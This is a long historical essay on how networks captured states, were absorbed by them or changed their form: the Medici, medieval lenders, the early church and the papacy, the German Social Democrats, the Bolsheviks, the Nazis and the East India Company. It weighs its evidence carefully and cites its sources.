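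Members of the Medici party were tied to the Medici but had few ties to each other. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with new men near home. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 36 per cent for four leading oligarch families, while 59 per cent of their business ties were within it, compared with 31 per cent for the same four families. The old families despised the new men and seldom met them, so the two groups were unlikely to combine against the Medici.

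The oligarchs had many more ties to one another, but these ties made it harder for them to act. In September 1434, their leader Rinaldo degli Albizzi told his supporters to assemble with their troops and seize the government. Only some came, and some of those drifted away while he sent for more. The Medici side mobilised at once, though its leader, Cosimo de' Medici, was in exile in Venice. The government recalled him and exiled his enemies.

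Cosimo had not designed this network. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the oligarchs stopped marrying into old families that had sympathised with the rebels, so those families had to look for spouses in other parts of the city. Wars between 1424 and 1433 brought ruinous taxes, and new men looked for patrons who could help them with their assessments. Most oligarchs refused, but the Medici had links to both groups and were free to respond. Padgett and Ansell think the family recognised the political value of its position only in the late 1420s.

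They do not think the Medici bank is enough to explain the family's power. It provided money for patronage, but the Alberti family had also been the pope's bankers and were still exiled. The Medici bank also employed many people from opposing families. In this case, wealth from an international network became political power only through local ties of marriage and patronage.

Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from private letters to and from the Medici, a method that tends to find families with direct links to them. Some of the wheel pattern may therefore come from the way the records survived. This bias is a weaker explanation for why the supporters had so few marriages and business dealings with one another, or why they acted together so much faster in 1434.

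### Displacement, capture and the risk of lending to rulers

Territorial states and Dutch shippers displaced the Hansa as a whole by taking over its work. Rulers suppressed its posts in Novgorod and London, while Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen were absorbed into the new order as small states. In Florence, the Medici captured the state. Cosimo de' Medici held the city's highest office for only three two-month terms, but foreign princes bypassed the officials and negotiated at his palace.

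Many merchants sought influence over rulers less directly, by lending to them. Rulers at war needed money faster than taxes came in, and a large trading company could supply it. In return, lenders could ask for trading privileges or control of a source of revenue. In the 1330s the Bardi and Peruzzi companies of Florence lent heavily to Edward III of England for his war against France. They received a share in the king's revenues and rights to export English wool, the raw material of the Florentine cloth industry.

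This influence lasted only as long as the king needed more loans and could not easily get them elsewhere. No court could force a king to repay, though a merchant court could ruin a trader who did not. A lender who had already lent a great deal was also under pressure to lend more, since refusing might cost him everything the king owed. Edward stopped repaying his Florentine creditors in the early 1340s. The Peruzzi company failed in 1343 and the Bardi in 1346. The chronicler Giovanni Villani wrote that the king owed the Peruzzi 600,000 florins and the Bardi 900,000. Later historians have argued that these figures are too high and that Florence's own wars and political troubles also contributed to the failures.

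Cosimo's loans to Florence were safer because he had a say in its government. During the wars he put a large part of his bank's assets into the city's short-term debt, which paid above-average returns. From November 1427 to December 1428, he also sat on the board responsible for this borrowing. Padgett and Ansell think that he may have made money while his opponents faced ruin, and that he came to look like the city's financial saviour. His successors had no such say in the governments they lent to abroad, and the bank's branches in London and Bruges lost heavily on loans to Edward IV of England and Charles the Bold of Burgundy. The bank collapsed in 1494, when the Florentines drove the Medici out. They returned in 1512 with the support of Spanish troops and the pope, and from 1532 they ruled Florence as dukes.

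## How did the Christian church rise inside an empire and then alongside kings?

The pope who helped restore the Medici in 1512 headed an organisation nearly 1,500 years old. The church had begun as a few small groups of Jews in a minor Roman province, with no soldiers, little money and no official permission. By the end of the fourth century Christianity had become the emperors' religion, and in the eleventh century the church's leaders began to claim authority over kings.

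### Inside the Roman Empire

In *Ideology transcendent*, the chapter on early Christianity in his first volume, Mann describes two ways shared beliefs can organise people. They can raise the morale of a group that already exists, as a common literary education did for Rome's ruling class. They can also be "transcendent", meaning they connect people across existing divisions of class and government. Christianity spread through all the major classes of the empire, and Mann calls the resulting community the Christian *ecumene*, from the Greek word for the inhabited world.

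Rome had built much of what the new religion needed. Emperors wanted roads, safe sea routes and towns so that they could move troops and collect taxes, but traders and craftsmen used them too. Paul, a tentmaker, also used them, preaching in ports and market towns and keeping in touch with his converts by letter. Traders and craftsmen often had skills and some money but no voice in local government, which landowners controlled. A Christian congregation gave them offices to hold, help when they were ill and a welcome from believers in other towns.

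Roman officials sometimes restricted private gatherings. When Pliny, a governor in northern Asia Minor, proposed a fire brigade of 150 men, the emperor Trajan refused because clubs in the region tended to turn political. But when Pliny asked around 112 what to do about Christians, Trajan told him not to search for them and to disregard anonymous accusations. Pliny was to execute people who admitted being Christian and free anyone who proved otherwise by worshipping the gods. The historian Keith Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and its Implications*, reads this reply as "almost benign neglect". Pliny had claimed the new superstition was spreading through towns and villages and had emptied the temples, but Hopkins suspects he was dealing with dozens of Christians, not hundreds. Hopkins thinks the rule against anonymous accusations helped protect Christians from large-scale persecution for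 well over a century.

A small number of literate Christian men held this network together. Hopkins estimates that for a century after Jesus's death, there were between a few dozen and two hundred of them at any one time, scattered around the Mediterranean. To agree on anything, they had to write to one another. The German church historian Adolf von Harnack found traces of about 50 Christian communities in the year 100. Hopkins calculates that if each community sent or received only two letters a year between the years 50 and 150, they wrote 10,000 letters, of which barely 50 survive.

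By the middle of the third century, the church had a substantial organisation. The bishop of Rome reported that his church had 46 priests and supported more than 1,500 widows and poor people. It paid for this with members' gifts and did not rely on money from the state.

### Stark's arithmetic

The American sociologist Rodney Stark showed in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that the religion could have grown from almost nothing to a majority in three centuries without converting whole crowds at once. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent a decade. By 350, after 31 decades, there would have been about 34 million Christians, more than half of an imperial population of roughly 60 million.

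Growth of 40 per cent a decade is only about 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, a congregation of 30 would have to gain one member a year, after allowing for births and deaths, and it could recruit that person from the friends and relatives of existing members. Stark pointed out that the Mormons had grown slightly faster than this for a century.

The calculation does not show that Christianity grew in this way. Nobody counted Christians at the time, and Stark chose a rate to match modern estimates that about a tenth of the empire was Christian in 300. Those estimates come largely from ancient writers' remarks about numbers, which Hopkins calls "sentimental opinions or metaphors". Tertullian, for example, wrote in the early third century that Christians were almost a majority in every city, which Hopkins doubts. It is also unclear whom to count, since some people attended Christian meetings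 and still sacrificed to the old gods.

Doubling the starting number would double every later figure and give 68 million Christians in 350, more than the whole population. Small changes in the rate make a much larger difference.

| Year | 30% a decade | 40% a decade | 50% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,800 | 7,500 | 11,400 |
| 200 | 67,000 | 218,000 | 657,000 |
| 300 | 0.9 million | 6.3 million | 38 million |
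| 350 | 3.4 million | 34 million | 288 million |

If the usual estimate for the year 300 is about right and the movement began with roughly 1,000 people, its average growth rate must have been close to 40 per cent per decade. Because this calculation assumes the estimate for 300, it is not independent evidence for it.

Growth was not steady either. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman stresses in The Ehrman Blog's *How Significant Was Early Christianity* that the rate is only an average over a long period. He estimates that the church grew by 300 per cent a decade for its first thirty years and more slowly after that, according to Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million*. The early pace could not have lasted, because it would have produced over a billion Christians by 160.

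Even so, the rough size of the figures helps explain why the government reacted so late. On Stark's curve, Christians were still well under 1 per cent of the population in 200. Herodian, who wrote a political history of the years 180 to 238, did not mention them. Meanwhile, their refusal to worship Rome's gods was becoming more serious. Romans believed neglecting the gods put the whole community at risk. Princeton University Press' *The politics of piety* explains that when the emperor Caracalla made nearly all free inhabitants citizens in 212, he tied them more closely to Roman law and Roman gods.

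Decius began the first systematic persecution across the empire in 250, Valerian followed in 257 and Diocletian in 303. Many Christians gave way, and even the bishop of Smyrna sacrificed to pagan gods. But Hopkins argues that Christianity was by then too well established for emperors to stamp out. He adds that persecution was good for Christian numbers, because they increased most in the century when it was worst. His evidence doesn't establish this, because any constant rate of growth adds the most people at the end. Numbers could have increased most in that century even if persecution had slowed conversion somewhat.

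### Did the church capture the empire?

In 312 Constantine won control of the western empire and credited his victory to the Christian God. Over the following years he returned confiscated property to the churches, paid for new buildings, excused clergy from expensive civic duties and allowed bishops to judge civil disputes. In 380 Theodosius I ordered his subjects to follow the faith of the bishops of Rome and Alexandria, and in 391 and 392 he banned sacrifice to the old gods.

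Stark thought that Constantine was responding to growth already under way. His figures cannot settle this, because they place over 80 per cent of the increase up to 350 after 300, and most of that under emperors who favoured the church. According to Club Troppo's *Elite Capture* (2023), Peter Heather's book *Christendom* puts more weight on the powerful, for whom conversion now meant better relations with the court. *Book Review*, a post about Heather's book by the blogger elhphysics, points out that governors had earlier ruled through local elites, but Diocletian's reforms created a much larger central bureaucracy. Ambitious landowners therefore had more to gain from the emperor's favour. The historian Peter Brown, however, doubted in his Tanner Lectures that laws and intolerance alone could account for the Christianisation of the empire.

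It is more accurate to say that the Roman state absorbed the church than that the church captured the state, though there is some evidence of capture. In 390, after the emperor Theodosius's troops massacred civilians in Thessalonica, Bishop Ambrose of Milan refused him communion until he did public penance. Bishops also pressed emperors for laws against pagans and heretics, and often got them. But they did not command the army, set taxes or choose emperors. Constantine summoned the bishops to the Council of Nicaea in 325, and he and his successors exiled those who caused trouble, including Athanasius of Alexandria, who was exiled five times. Church provinces also largely followed the boundaries of Roman ones.

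The empire never fully absorbed the church, because emperors never gained control over belief. Constantine made the rulings of Nicaea binding on all Christians, and his successors tried to enforce orthodoxy. Michael Kulikowski, in a chapter of *Mercury's Wings*, a volume on ancient communications, describes two results that nobody foresaw. Their efforts strengthened the church's regional groupings and lines of communication so much that these survived the fall of the western empire. And because emperors could not serve as arbiters of doctrine, lay people who wanted guidance turned to other, often competing, authorities.

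### The popes against the emperors

After the last western emperor lost his throne in 476, the church was the only organisation whose members still worked together across most of western Europe. Mann argued that its shared norms kept some peace among people who lived under different lords. According to Schroeder, Mann considered this "normative pacification" necessary for the rise of modern Europe. It helped merchants trade across dozens of jurisdictions because they could expect strangers to fear breaking the same oath.

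Kings and nobles still controlled much of the church. By the eleventh century they chose most bishops, who held large estates and supplied soldiers. German emperors relied on bishops particularly heavily because a bishop, unlike a count, had no legitimate son to succeed him, so the emperor could give the post to someone he trusted. At a ceremony called investiture, the ruler handed the new bishop a ring and a staff. Reformers in Rome considered this corrupt. In 1059 they gave the cardinals the leading role in electing popes, and in the 1070s Pope Gregory VII forbade rulers to invest bishops.

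Henry IV of Germany, the future emperor, declared Gregory deposed in 1076. Gregory excommunicated him and released his subjects from their oaths of loyalty. German princes, who had their own reasons to rebel, threatened to choose a new king, and in January 1077 Henry stood for three days as a penitent outside the castle of Canossa until Gregory absolved him. But Gregory had no army to match Henry's, and excommunication worked only while powerful men found it useful. Henry recovered, took Rome in 1084 and installed another pope, and Gregory died in exile. In 1122 their successors compromised in the Concordat of Worms. The emperor gave up investing bishops with the ring and staff, but in Germany he could attend their elections and grant each bishop his lands.

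### What rulers copied from the church

The conflict affected much more than the choice of bishops. In *Sacred Foundations* (2023), Anna Grzymała-Busse uses evidence on papal conflicts, excommunications and church institutions to argue that the papacy shaped European states because popes weakened their rivals and rulers copied the church.

Popes weakened rulers by supporting their enemies. They backed the towns of northern Italy, which defeated the emperor Frederick Barbarossa in 1176 and kept much of their self-government. In 1245 Innocent IV declared Frederick II deposed, and after Frederick's death Germany had no generally accepted ruler until 1273. Grzymała-Busse concludes that such conflicts kept Europe divided for centuries and encouraged independent towns. If so, popes helped keep open some of the gaps between rulers in which the merchants of Florence and Lübeck prospered. The evidence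 that papal conflict and political division went together is stronger than the evidence that one caused the other, because popes quarrelled most with the emperors who ruled closest to Rome, and those emperors might have struggled to hold Germany and Italy together anyway.

Rulers copied the church because it had more trained people and better methods. Grzymała-Busse lists chanceries (the offices that wrote and kept official documents), taxation, courts and councils among their borrowings. Several examples show how this could happen:

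- Copies of the popes' letters survive in a nearly continuous series from 1198. The English chancery began keeping rolls of royal documents in 1199, when Hubert Walter, the archbishop of Canterbury, became chancellor.
- In 1215 Pope Innocent III's Fourth Lateran Council forbade priests to bless trials by ordeal, in which an accused person might have to carry hot iron. English judges turned to juries, while many courts on the continent adopted the church's procedure of questioning witnesses and writing down their answers.
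- From 1199 popes taxed the incomes of clergy to pay for crusades. Kings later obtained a share of such taxes and used the church's valuations to collect their own.
- Church lawyers developed the rule that a representative with full powers could bind the people who had sent him. Edward I of England asked for representatives of this kind in 1295. In his summons to the clergy he quoted a maxim from Roman law, which church lawyers had made into a principle of government, that what touches all should be approved by all.

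The same people often served both the church and the king. Kings needed men who could read Latin and draft documents, and most such men were clerics. A king could pay them with a church post instead of a salary. Padgett and Powell call this mechanism transposition, and it links the two organisations more convincingly than resemblance alone.

Scholars who follow Charles Tilly would reply that war gave kings the reason to build strong administrations, and that kings would have found the methods somewhere. England partly supports this. Its kings were collecting a land tax across the country before Gregory VII was pope, and royal accounts survive from 1130. The Norman kings of Sicily took many of their methods from Greek and Arab officials. In a review of *Sacred foundations*, Ryan Saylor (2023) praises the book's breadth and originality but points out that its claim is cautious. *Sacred foundations*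 says that the medieval church "fundamentally shaped state formation in Europe", but does not claim that it "somehow determined the course of European state development".

With that limit, her case is persuasive, and the papacy is the clearest case so far of a network that changed the form of states. Her best evidence is courts and representative assemblies, because the legal rules can be traced in some detail from church lawyers to royal summonses. Taxation is weaker evidence, since kings had other models. War explains why rulers wanted money and soldiers, but not why so many of them asked for consent through representatives with full legal powers, or why they staffed their offices with clerics.

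### How kings reversed the balance

Kings used methods they had learned from the church to resist it. In 1296 Pope Boniface VIII forbade rulers to tax the clergy without his consent. Philip IV of France, who needed money for a war with England, banned the export of gold and silver, which cut off the pope's French income. Boniface gave way the next year and allowed the king to tax clergy in an emergency.

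They quarrelled again in 1301, when Philip arrested a bishop. Boniface declared that every human being must submit to the pope to be saved. Philip called an assembly of clergy, nobles and townsmen in Paris in 1302 and won its support. The next year his minister Guillaume de Nogaret, a former law professor, seized the pope at Anagni, south of Rome, with a band of armed men. The townspeople freed Boniface, but he died within weeks. In 1305 the cardinals elected a Frenchman, Clement V, who moved the papal court to Avignon, on the border of France. Gregory VII had used Henry's own princes against him, but Boniface found no such allies in France, where Philip had secured the support of his nobles and most of his bishops.

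### The destruction of the Templars

The Knights Templar were among the first to suffer from the pope's weakness. A group of knights founded the order in Jerusalem around 1119 to protect pilgrims, and from 1139 it answered only to the pope, not to local bishops. Donors gave it estates across Europe, which paid for its fighting in the East. Because the Templars had strong buildings, a reputation for honesty and houses in many countries, people began to deposit money with them in one place and withdraw it in another. For much of the thirteenth century, the French kings kept their treasury at the order's house in Paris.

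The order lost its main purpose in 1291, when Muslim forces took Acre, the last major Christian stronghold in the Holy Land. Philip was short of money after wars against England and Flanders. He had borrowed from the Templars and from Italian bankers, reduced the silver in his coins, and in 1306 expelled the Jews from France and seized their property. When riots broke out in Paris that year over his currency, he took shelter in the Templars' fortress.

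On 13 October 1307, royal officers arrested Templars across France on charges of denying Christ, spitting on the cross and worshipping an idol. Under torture or the threat of it, 134 of the 138 men whom inquisitors questioned in Paris confessed to at least some of this. Clement protested but then ordered arrests in other countries, partly to regain control of the case. By the spring of 1310, nearly 600 Templars had come forward to defend the order before a papal commission. In May the archbishop of Sens, whose brother was one of Philip's ministers, had 54 of them burned as relapsed heretics, and the defence collapsed. Clement dissolved the order in 1312 without convicting it.

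Historians disagree about Philip's motives. He was pious and may have believed the charges. But the confessions are poor evidence that the charges were true, since Templars in Cyprus, where the order had its headquarters, consistently denied them. Philip's treatment of other people whose money he could seize suggests that his finances mattered a good deal. Clement gave the order's lands to the Hospitallers, another military order, but Philip had the use of them for several years, and the Hospitallers had to pay him 200,000 livres for money he claimed to have lost at the Paris Temple.

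The king who suppressed the Templars owed them money. The Bardi and Peruzzi companies later failed partly because Edward III did not repay them, but he had no need to arrest his bankers, who could simply stop lending. The Templars were easier to seize because much of their wealth was in land and buildings, and few of the brothers in France were fighting men. In Aragon, where they held castles, some resisted royal troops until 1309. The order's legal independence everywhere depended on the pope, so it offered little protection once he could not stand up to a king.

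### Appointments and seizures

Other rulers gained control of the church more gradually. From 1351 the English parliament passed laws to stop popes from filling English church posts and to limit appeals to papal courts. Between 1378 and 1417, rival popes competed for recognition, and kings could ask for concessions in return for their support. In 1516 Pope Leo X allowed Francis I of France to nominate the kingdom's bishops and most of its abbots. Kings had thus regained much of the control over the church that Gregory VII had tried to take from them, and they now had royal courts and tax officials to help them keep it.

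During the Reformation, some rulers broke with Rome. Gustav Vasa of Sweden, who owed Lübeck money for helping him win the throne, began taking church property in 1527. Henry VIII made himself head of the English church in 1534 and closed about 800 monasteries and other religious houses by 1540. He sold much of their land to pay for wars, which gave the buyers a reason to oppose any return to the old arrangement. The French king had less to gain from a break because he already controlled the best church appointments. Whether or not their ruler broke with Rome, the clergy kept their parishes and much of their influence over daily life but became more dependent on the crown. The church was therefore subordinated as an independent power, and in England the monasteries were suppressed.

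The pope remained a ruler in central Italy and the head of an international church, but he could no longer decide how states should treat one another. According to Schroeder, Mann argues that the shared norms of the state system gradually replaced those of Christendom. Innocent X condemned the 1648 Peace of Westphalia for its concessions to Protestants, but the governments that signed it had already included a clause declaring that no such protest would have any force.

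## How did political parties grow outside the state and then enter it?

By the nineteenth century, most European states had their churches under control, but few of their institutions represented the workers whom industry was bringing together. A factory put hundreds of workers under one roof with the same employer and the same complaints. Many could not vote, or their votes counted for little, and courts often punished strikers. Mass parties grew among these workers, enrolling members in large numbers and keeping them organised between elections.

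Earlier parties had needed little organisation. *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy* (Katz and Mair, 1995) describes them as committees of men who ran the state or had close ties of family and interest to those who did. The newer parties had few rich patrons, so they collected small subscriptions from many members. They made up for their lack of personal influence with numbers and discipline. Because they had little access to commercial newspapers, they printed their own.

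The German Social Democrats built the largest of these parties. One of their founders, August Bebel, was a wood turner who learned to run meetings in a liberal-backed workers' educational association in Leipzig. He then used those skills for socialism, an example of what Padgett and Powell call transposition. A worker could pay dues to a socialist union, read the party newspaper in a tavern and sing in a workers' choir. The newspapers also hired men whom employers had blacklisted. German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, but the Reichstag could not choose or dismiss the chancellor. Prussia, by far the largest German state, gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax when electing its own parliament. As late as 1903, the Social Democrats won nearly 19 per cent of the vote there but no seats.

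### What the anti-socialist law banned

In May and June 1878, two men tried to kill the German emperor, Wilhelm I. German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)* explains that the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, blamed the Social Democrats "though he knew better". He called an election, and the new, more conservative Reichstag passed his Anti-Socialist Law. In *Speech against the German Social Democrats*, Bismarck defended the law as self-preservation, arguing that socialists slandered the monarchy and the army and encouraged violence.

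The law required the police to ban societies, meetings, publications and fundraising that served socialist efforts to overthrow the existing order. The police could confiscate a banned society's funds, and the ban also covered the same society under a new name. Ordinary members risked three months in prison, while organisers and anyone who provided a meeting place risked a year. In districts where the government saw a threat to public safety, it could require police permission for most meetings and expel people it considered dangerous.

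But the law let the party keep its seats in the Reichstag. Socialists could stand for election. Even in the threatened districts, they did not need police permission for election meetings, although the police could break up a meeting if they judged that it promoted revolution. An 1880 amendment stopped the police from using their power to expel people to keep deputies away from parliament. Newspapers could lawfully report what the deputies said there. Outside parliament, agents and secret presses spread the party's message, often under cover of recreational clubs. The party printed its main newspaper in Zurich and smuggled it into Germany, and it held its congresses abroad.

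| Reichstag election | Social Democratic votes | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 493,000 | 9.1% |
| 1878, before the law | 437,000 | 7.6% |
| 1881 | 312,000 | 6.1% |
| 1884 | 550,000 | 9.7% |
| 1887 | 763,000 | 10.1% |
| 1890 | 1,427,000 | 19.7% |

The party started with 124,000 votes in 1871, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Election Results in Overview*. In the first election under the law, in 1881, its share of the vote fell by only 1.5 percentage points, which Wikipedia's *1881 German federal election* treats as a small drop in the circumstances. In January 1890, the Reichstag refused to renew the law, partly because Bismarck's allies disagreed about the power of expulsion. A month later, the Social Democrats won more votes than any other party for the first time, according to Wikipedia's *1890 German federal election*. They got only 35 of the 397 seats,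 because electoral districts had not kept up with the growth of the cities and other parties often combined against them in run-offs. The law expired that September, after courts sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison.

German History in Documents and Images ranks the campaign among Bismarck's greatest political miscalculations and adds that shared hardship strengthened the party's solidarity. The figures support the conclusion that a ban with these gaps could not stop a network that had its own money, readers and meeting places. They do not establish that persecution caused the party's growth, since industry was expanding throughout these years and the party's vote tripled again between 1890 and 1912, when it was legal.

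Bismarck also tried to win workers over. The Reichstag passed compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. He had other motives too, including tying workers to the new empire, but in 1884 he told the Reichstag that even this moderate progress in social reform would not exist without the Social Democrats and the fear they inspired. His admission is good evidence that the party changed the state long before it entered the government, because he was its chief opponent.

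### How officials came to run the party

As the Social Democrats succeeded, they developed a bureaucracy of their own. Robert Michels, a German sociologist who was active in the party between 1902 and 1907, described its effects in *Political Parties* (1911). In *Oligarchy*, an abridged version of the book, Michels starts from the fact that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly, negotiate with employers or check the accounts, so they elect delegates. At first the delegates keep their ordinary jobs and do the party's work for little or no pay. As the work becomes more complicated, the party needs full-time officials who know the law, the finances and the rules of debate. Members then find it hard to judge the officials' work and even harder to replace them.

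From 1906 the party trained officials at its own school in Berlin. Michels counted 141 students in 1910–11, of whom 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended and 40 had to return to manual labour. In some towns, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and elsewhere they silenced critics by threatening to resign. Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy", a claim that became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

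The word "law" is too strong. Michels admitted that members could change their leaders, and that leaders often gave way to members to keep rivals out. When the Ruhr miners went on strike in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, he said it was because the leaders had threatened a strike for months and the miners had believed them. If he can count both obedience and revolt as effects of leadership, few events could prove him wrong. But his narrower claim that permanent staff gain an advantage over part-time members is convincing. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises his theory but accepts that officials tend to dominate large parties.

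His account also helps explain why a party that talked of revolution could come to terms with the state. By 1914 the party had about a million members, along with buildings, newspapers and thousands of jobs that a new ban would have put at risk. That August its deputies voted for war loans. Fear of suppression was one reason, although many also believed Germany was defending itself against Russia.

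### The Bolsheviks and a broken state

Russian socialists had far less room to organise openly. The tsar allowed no elected national parliament until 1906, and his police arrested union organisers. In 1902 Vladimir Lenin called for a party led by full-time revolutionaries who worked in secret. His faction, the Bolsheviks, formed when the Russian Social Democrats split the following year. At the start of 1917 the faction probably had fewer than 25,000 members in an empire of more than 160 million people, and Lenin was living in Zurich.

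Mann argues in the introduction to his third volume that there would have been no Bolshevik Revolution without the First World War. He thinks a major crisis exposes weaknesses that would otherwise have mattered little. When established institutions no longer seem to work, people also become more willing to follow untried ideologies. Some of these ideologies, in his words, "break interstitially through existing institutions" and draw converts from many networks.

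The war exposed such weaknesses in Russia. The army drafted millions of peasants, and the war overloaded the railways that carried food to the cities. In February 1917, by the Russian calendar, crowds in Petrograd demanded bread, and soldiers ordered to fire on them joined them instead. The tsar abdicated. A Provisional Government took over the ministries, but workers and soldiers elected their own councils, called soviets. The Petrograd Soviet told the troops to obey the government's orders only when they did not conflict with its own. The old police force fell apart. The government stayed in the war, and after its summer offensive failed, more soldiers deserted and peasants seized land.

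The Bolsheviks promised peace, land and power to the soviets, and by September they had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. In October, soldiers and armed workers under their direction took the capital's railway stations, telephone exchange and Winter Palace. Few troops were willing to defend the government. The party had grown quickly by then, so the takeover was more than the work of a few conspirators, but in November the party won only about a quarter of the votes for a constituent assembly. The Socialist Revolutionaries, who had more support among peasants, won more, and Lenin's government closed the assembly after a single sitting.

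We can't know how 1917 would have gone without the war, but Russia's earlier defeat by Japan offers a comparison. In 1905 strikes and mutinies spread, and workers set up a soviet in the capital. Most of the army still obeyed orders, and in December it crushed an armed rising in Moscow. The dynasty survived, although it faced some of the same revolutionaries as in 1917. Military defeat allowed revolutionaries to capture the state only when the tsar could no longer rely on his soldiers.

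The Bolsheviks took several years to merge their party with the state. They created a secret police force and, to fight a civil war, a new army that used tens of thousands of former tsarist officers under the supervision of party commissars. By the early 1920s they had outlawed or crushed the other parties, and in 1921 they banned organised factions within their own. Party committees kept lists of important posts in ministries, factories and unions and decided who filled them, so an ambitious official needed the party's approval. Much of the party's work came to consist of running the state. Joseph Stalin became head of the party's secretariat in 1922 and used its control of appointments to defeat his rivals. He ruled the country for more than a decade before he formally became head of its government in 1941.

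### Parties that live on public money

In Western Europe the merger was slower and less complete. Katz and Mair describe how mass parties won the vote for their supporters and then entered government. Older parties copied the mass parties' branches and congresses but left more power with their own members of parliament. Once workers had political rights and the state provided welfare and schooling for everyone, people had less need for a party that organised their whole lives. Parties of the left and right began to seek votes from every class, increasingly through television. Campaign costs grew faster than membership.

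Katz and Mair argue that parties turned to the state for money from about 1970. When in government, they wrote laws that gave parties public subsidies and regulated their access to broadcasting. The money often depended on previous election results, which favoured established parties. Katz and Mair conclude that parties have become "semi-state agencies" and that rivals now form a kind of cartel. The parties still compete, but they share an interest in making defeat less damaging. In Britain and Ireland, for example, opposition parties receive larger subsidies than governing ones. Katz and Mair expected the pattern to be strongest in countries with generous subsidies and a tradition of cooperation between parties, such as Austria, Germany and Sweden, and weakest in Britain.

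Subsidies can also help newcomers. Susan Scarrow, in *Party subsidies and the freezing of party competition* (2007), contrasts the cartel thesis with the view that public money encourages people to form new parties and keeps fragile ones alive. In the 1979 European election, for example, an alliance of German environmental groups won 3.2 per cent of the vote and no seats, but it received more than four million marks in public funds, which helped its members found the Greens as a national party the next year. Whether subsidies help newcomers depends largely on how many votes a party needs to qualify.

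Katz and Mair had accepted in 1995 that a cartel could not keep every challenger out, and that parties such as the National Front in France gained support by attacking the "cosy" arrangements of the others. In *The Cartel Party Thesis* (2009), they answered what they saw as misreadings but still held that parties increasingly use state resources to limit competition. They make a stronger case that parties depend on public money than that they exclude rivals. In these countries the state has absorbed the parties, but the parties have also partly captured the state, since those that receive the money also write the rules for it. However, they have to share the state with one another, and voters can still remove a government.

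### Collapse and appointment

The German Social Democrats and the Bolsheviks both claimed to follow Marx and had belonged to the same international federation of socialist parties, so doctrine alone cannot explain why their paths differed so much. The strength of each state explains more. Imperial Germany could police its socialists, bargain with them and give them something to lose, but the Russian state in 1917 could not defend its own ministries. This suggests that a new network can capture a state that is collapsing, but that a strong state absorbs it.

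However, a party does not always capture a state that collapses. In November 1918, after Germany's defeat, sailors and soldiers mutinied, the emperor fled and the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert became head of the government. He kept the civil service in place, made an agreement with the army command and held elections within ten weeks. His party had an opportunity somewhat like Lenin's but had spent decades preparing to win a parliamentary majority.

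The Nazi party is a harder case because it captured a state that still worked. Its first attempt fits the generalisation. Adolf Hitler tried to seize power in Munich in 1923 but failed when the Bavarian police fired on his followers and the army stayed loyal to the government. He then turned to elections while his paramilitaries fought opponents in the streets. Schroeder says Mann treats such street organisations as a prime example of how ideology strengthens a movement's morale. In July 1932 the Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote, more than any other party.

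In January 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. The army, courts, police and tax offices were all working. Within two months Hitler had emergency powers to arrest opponents and an act that let his cabinet make laws without parliament. Mann argues that there would have been no significant fascism without the First World War, but the war had ended fourteen years earlier.

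In 1933 the German administration still functioned, but the agreement on how to govern had broken down. Since 1930, chancellors had lacked a stable majority and had relied on the president's emergency decrees. Conservatives around Hindenburg wanted Hitler's voters and expected to control him. A new network can therefore capture a state when the state breaks down, but also when people who already hold power let the network in. This wider rule could become true by definition unless observers look for warning signs before the outcome is known, such as soldiers who disobey orders or governments that cannot pass a budget through parliament.

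A working state also made Hitler's government far more effective against its opponents. In March 1933 the Social Democratic deputies still free to attend voted against the act that gave him the power to legislate. The government destroyed the socialist unions in May and banned the party in June. The Social Democrats had kept their deputies and gained votes through twelve years of Bismarck's law, but they lost their legal organisation in Germany within five months of Hitler's appointment.

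## What does the East India Company show about firms that govern?

The English East India Company started as a group of London merchants who wanted to buy spices in Asia. Unlike the German Social Democrats and the first Christians, who organised without official permission, it had a royal charter before its first ships sailed. Two centuries later it was collecting taxes, running courts and commanding one of the largest armies in the world. Historians use the term "company-state" for a trading company that also governs, and several recent writers have compared frontier AI developers to company-states.

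### From a charter to the taxes of Bengal

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600. For fifteen years, no other English subject could trade east of the Cape of Good Hope without the Company's permission. At first, investors funded one voyage at a time and shared out the proceeds when the ships returned, which left little money for permanent posts. In 1657 the Company moved to a permanent joint stock, so the capital stayed in the business while investors bought and sold shares.

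For most of its first century, the Company was a minor trading partner of the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of northern India and let it open a trading post at Surat, on the west coast, in 1613. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes how one of the Company's agents, Francis Day, looked for a site near the weaving centres of the south-east coast where ships could anchor and the Company could build a fort. In 1639 a local ruler granted him the land that became Madras. Charles II acquired Bombay from Portugal as part of his wife's dowry and leased it to the Company in 1668 for £10 a year. Company traders settled at Calcutta in 1690. In these towns the Company held courts, charged customs duties and kept soldiers. But when it went to war with the emperor Aurangzeb in 1686, it lost and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine.

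The forts became more valuable after Aurangzeb died in 1707 and his empire began to break up. Provincial governors, including the nawab of Bengal, ruled almost independently. The English and French companies took sides in their wars and trained Indian infantry, called sepoys, to fight in the European manner. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daula captured Calcutta, where the Company had strengthened its fort without his consent. Robert Clive retook the town for the Company and then conspired with the nawab's enemies, who included his general Mir Jafar and the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but much of the nawab's army did not fight. Mir Jafar became nawab and rewarded his allies, giving Clive alone £234,000.

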